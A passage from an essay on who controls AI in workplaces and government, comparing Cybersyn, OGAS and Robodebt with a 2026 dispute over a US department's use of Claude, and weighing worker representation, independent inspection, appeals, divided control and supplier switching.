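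The systems also differ in scale. A weaver could have understood five indicators for his own mill and said which one was missing, but nobody can explain a large AI model that fully to its users, because even its developers only partly understand how it works. People who want a say over such a system will probably get further by helping to decide where an employer may use it, what records it may read and who must approve its decisions.

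Historians of the Soviet project draw a nearly opposite lesson. Safronov blames its failure on a lack of command, and Peters admires the well-managed subsidies behind ARPANET. But they are explaining why the Soviet network was never finished, while Medina is asking whom such a system serves. A single body with firm authority might have completed OGAS by 1980, but that would have given the reformers who feared closer supervision from Moscow even more reason to worry.

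These lessons all come from unfinished projects in largely state-run economies. They are more useful for finding weak points in a proposed remedy than for proving that it will work.

### Workers' say over workplace AI

Beer's own preferred remedy was to give workers a part in designing the system. In Chile, telling Cybersyn's engineers to consult workers had almost no effect, while the factory committees gained real authority. The difference was probably that the committees had the power to decide, whereas engineers in a hurry had little reason to listen to workers without it.

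There is little evidence from 2025 and 2026 on whether workers have gained such power over AI, and most of it is discouraging. Only about a quarter of the employees in Gallup's August survey said their employer had explained its plans for AI, and workers can hardly influence plans they have not heard about. The figure does not measure influence directly, though, and a few workplaces may have strong agreements that a national average would hide.

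AI companies' employees have been more active. In March 2026, a group from OpenAI and Google filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic against the department, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Like the staff who asked the government to help pace AI development, they were heard but had no vote. They are also among the hardest workers in the economy to replace, so ordinary office workers will probably find it harder to be heard.

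A representative with a seat on a company's AI committee would need time, training and access to test results. Without them, he would leave the hard decisions to the engineers, as many Chilean representatives did with investment.

### Independent checks and rights of appeal

An independent check works only if the checker can get information without asking the people being checked. The Australian Ombudsman cleared Robodebt after relying on information from the departments that ran it. Claude Gov's testing is better designed in this respect, because Anthropic neither performs nor supervises it. Nobody had a comparable way to check how the department used Claude. Anthropic would have had to ask the department's analysts whether they were using Claude to watch Americans.

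An outside inspector with access to the department's records could fill that gap without showing military secrets to a supplier. The inspector could also compare a sample of the model's actual uses with what officials had reported. Keeping the inspector independent would be difficult. Gosplan was a poor judge of the TsSU's network because it wanted to lead the project itself, and a department that inspected its own use of AI would also have a stake in the result.

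Rights of appeal help people who already know that a decision has harmed them. Dutch students could have an official review their case, whereas Robodebt made people prove that they owed nothing. An appeal therefore needs to come early enough to matter and put the burden of proof on whoever relies on the machine.

Anthropic won a preliminary injunction in California but waited nearly six months for a full ruling there. By then the department had moved most of its systems to other suppliers. If a well-funded company with excellent lawyers could not get a complete remedy in time, a tenant or a welfare recipient has little chance of one unless the decision against them is put on hold until their appeal is heard.

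### Divided control and changing supplier

Dividing control among several bodies prevents any one of them from taking all of it, but the Soviet ministries showed how much duplicated work it can cause. Divided control also caused a problem in the American dispute, where two courts examined much the same conduct under different laws and the department could rely on the one that agreed with it. Divided control protects people best when each body can say no to the others and none can get around a refusal by finding a more willing partner.

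The ability to change supplier has the opposite weakness, because it protects the customer well but also lets the customer leave a supplier whose limits protect other people. A company that raised its prices or put hidden behaviour in its models would risk losing the contract. The Pentagon's experience suggests that even a very large customer can move most of its work within a few months, though its officials have not made the cost clear.

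Suppose a government wants to use AI improperly, and each of three suppliers has an independent 80 per cent chance of refusing.

- If only one supplier exists, the chance that it agrees is 20 per cent.
- If there are three and the government needs any one of them, the chance of finding a willing one is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent.
- If the government needs all three to agree, the chance is 0.2³, or less than 1 per cent.

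Davidson and his co-authors had the last case in mind when they proposed buying critical AI from several suppliers. The Pentagon was in the second position, where it needed only one company to accept its terms, so having more companies to choose from made a refusal easier to get around. More suppliers would restrain a government only if its systems couldn't work without each supplier's part, or if the limits were in a law that bound every supplier. A law would also answer Thayer's objection, because elected representatives would have set the terms.
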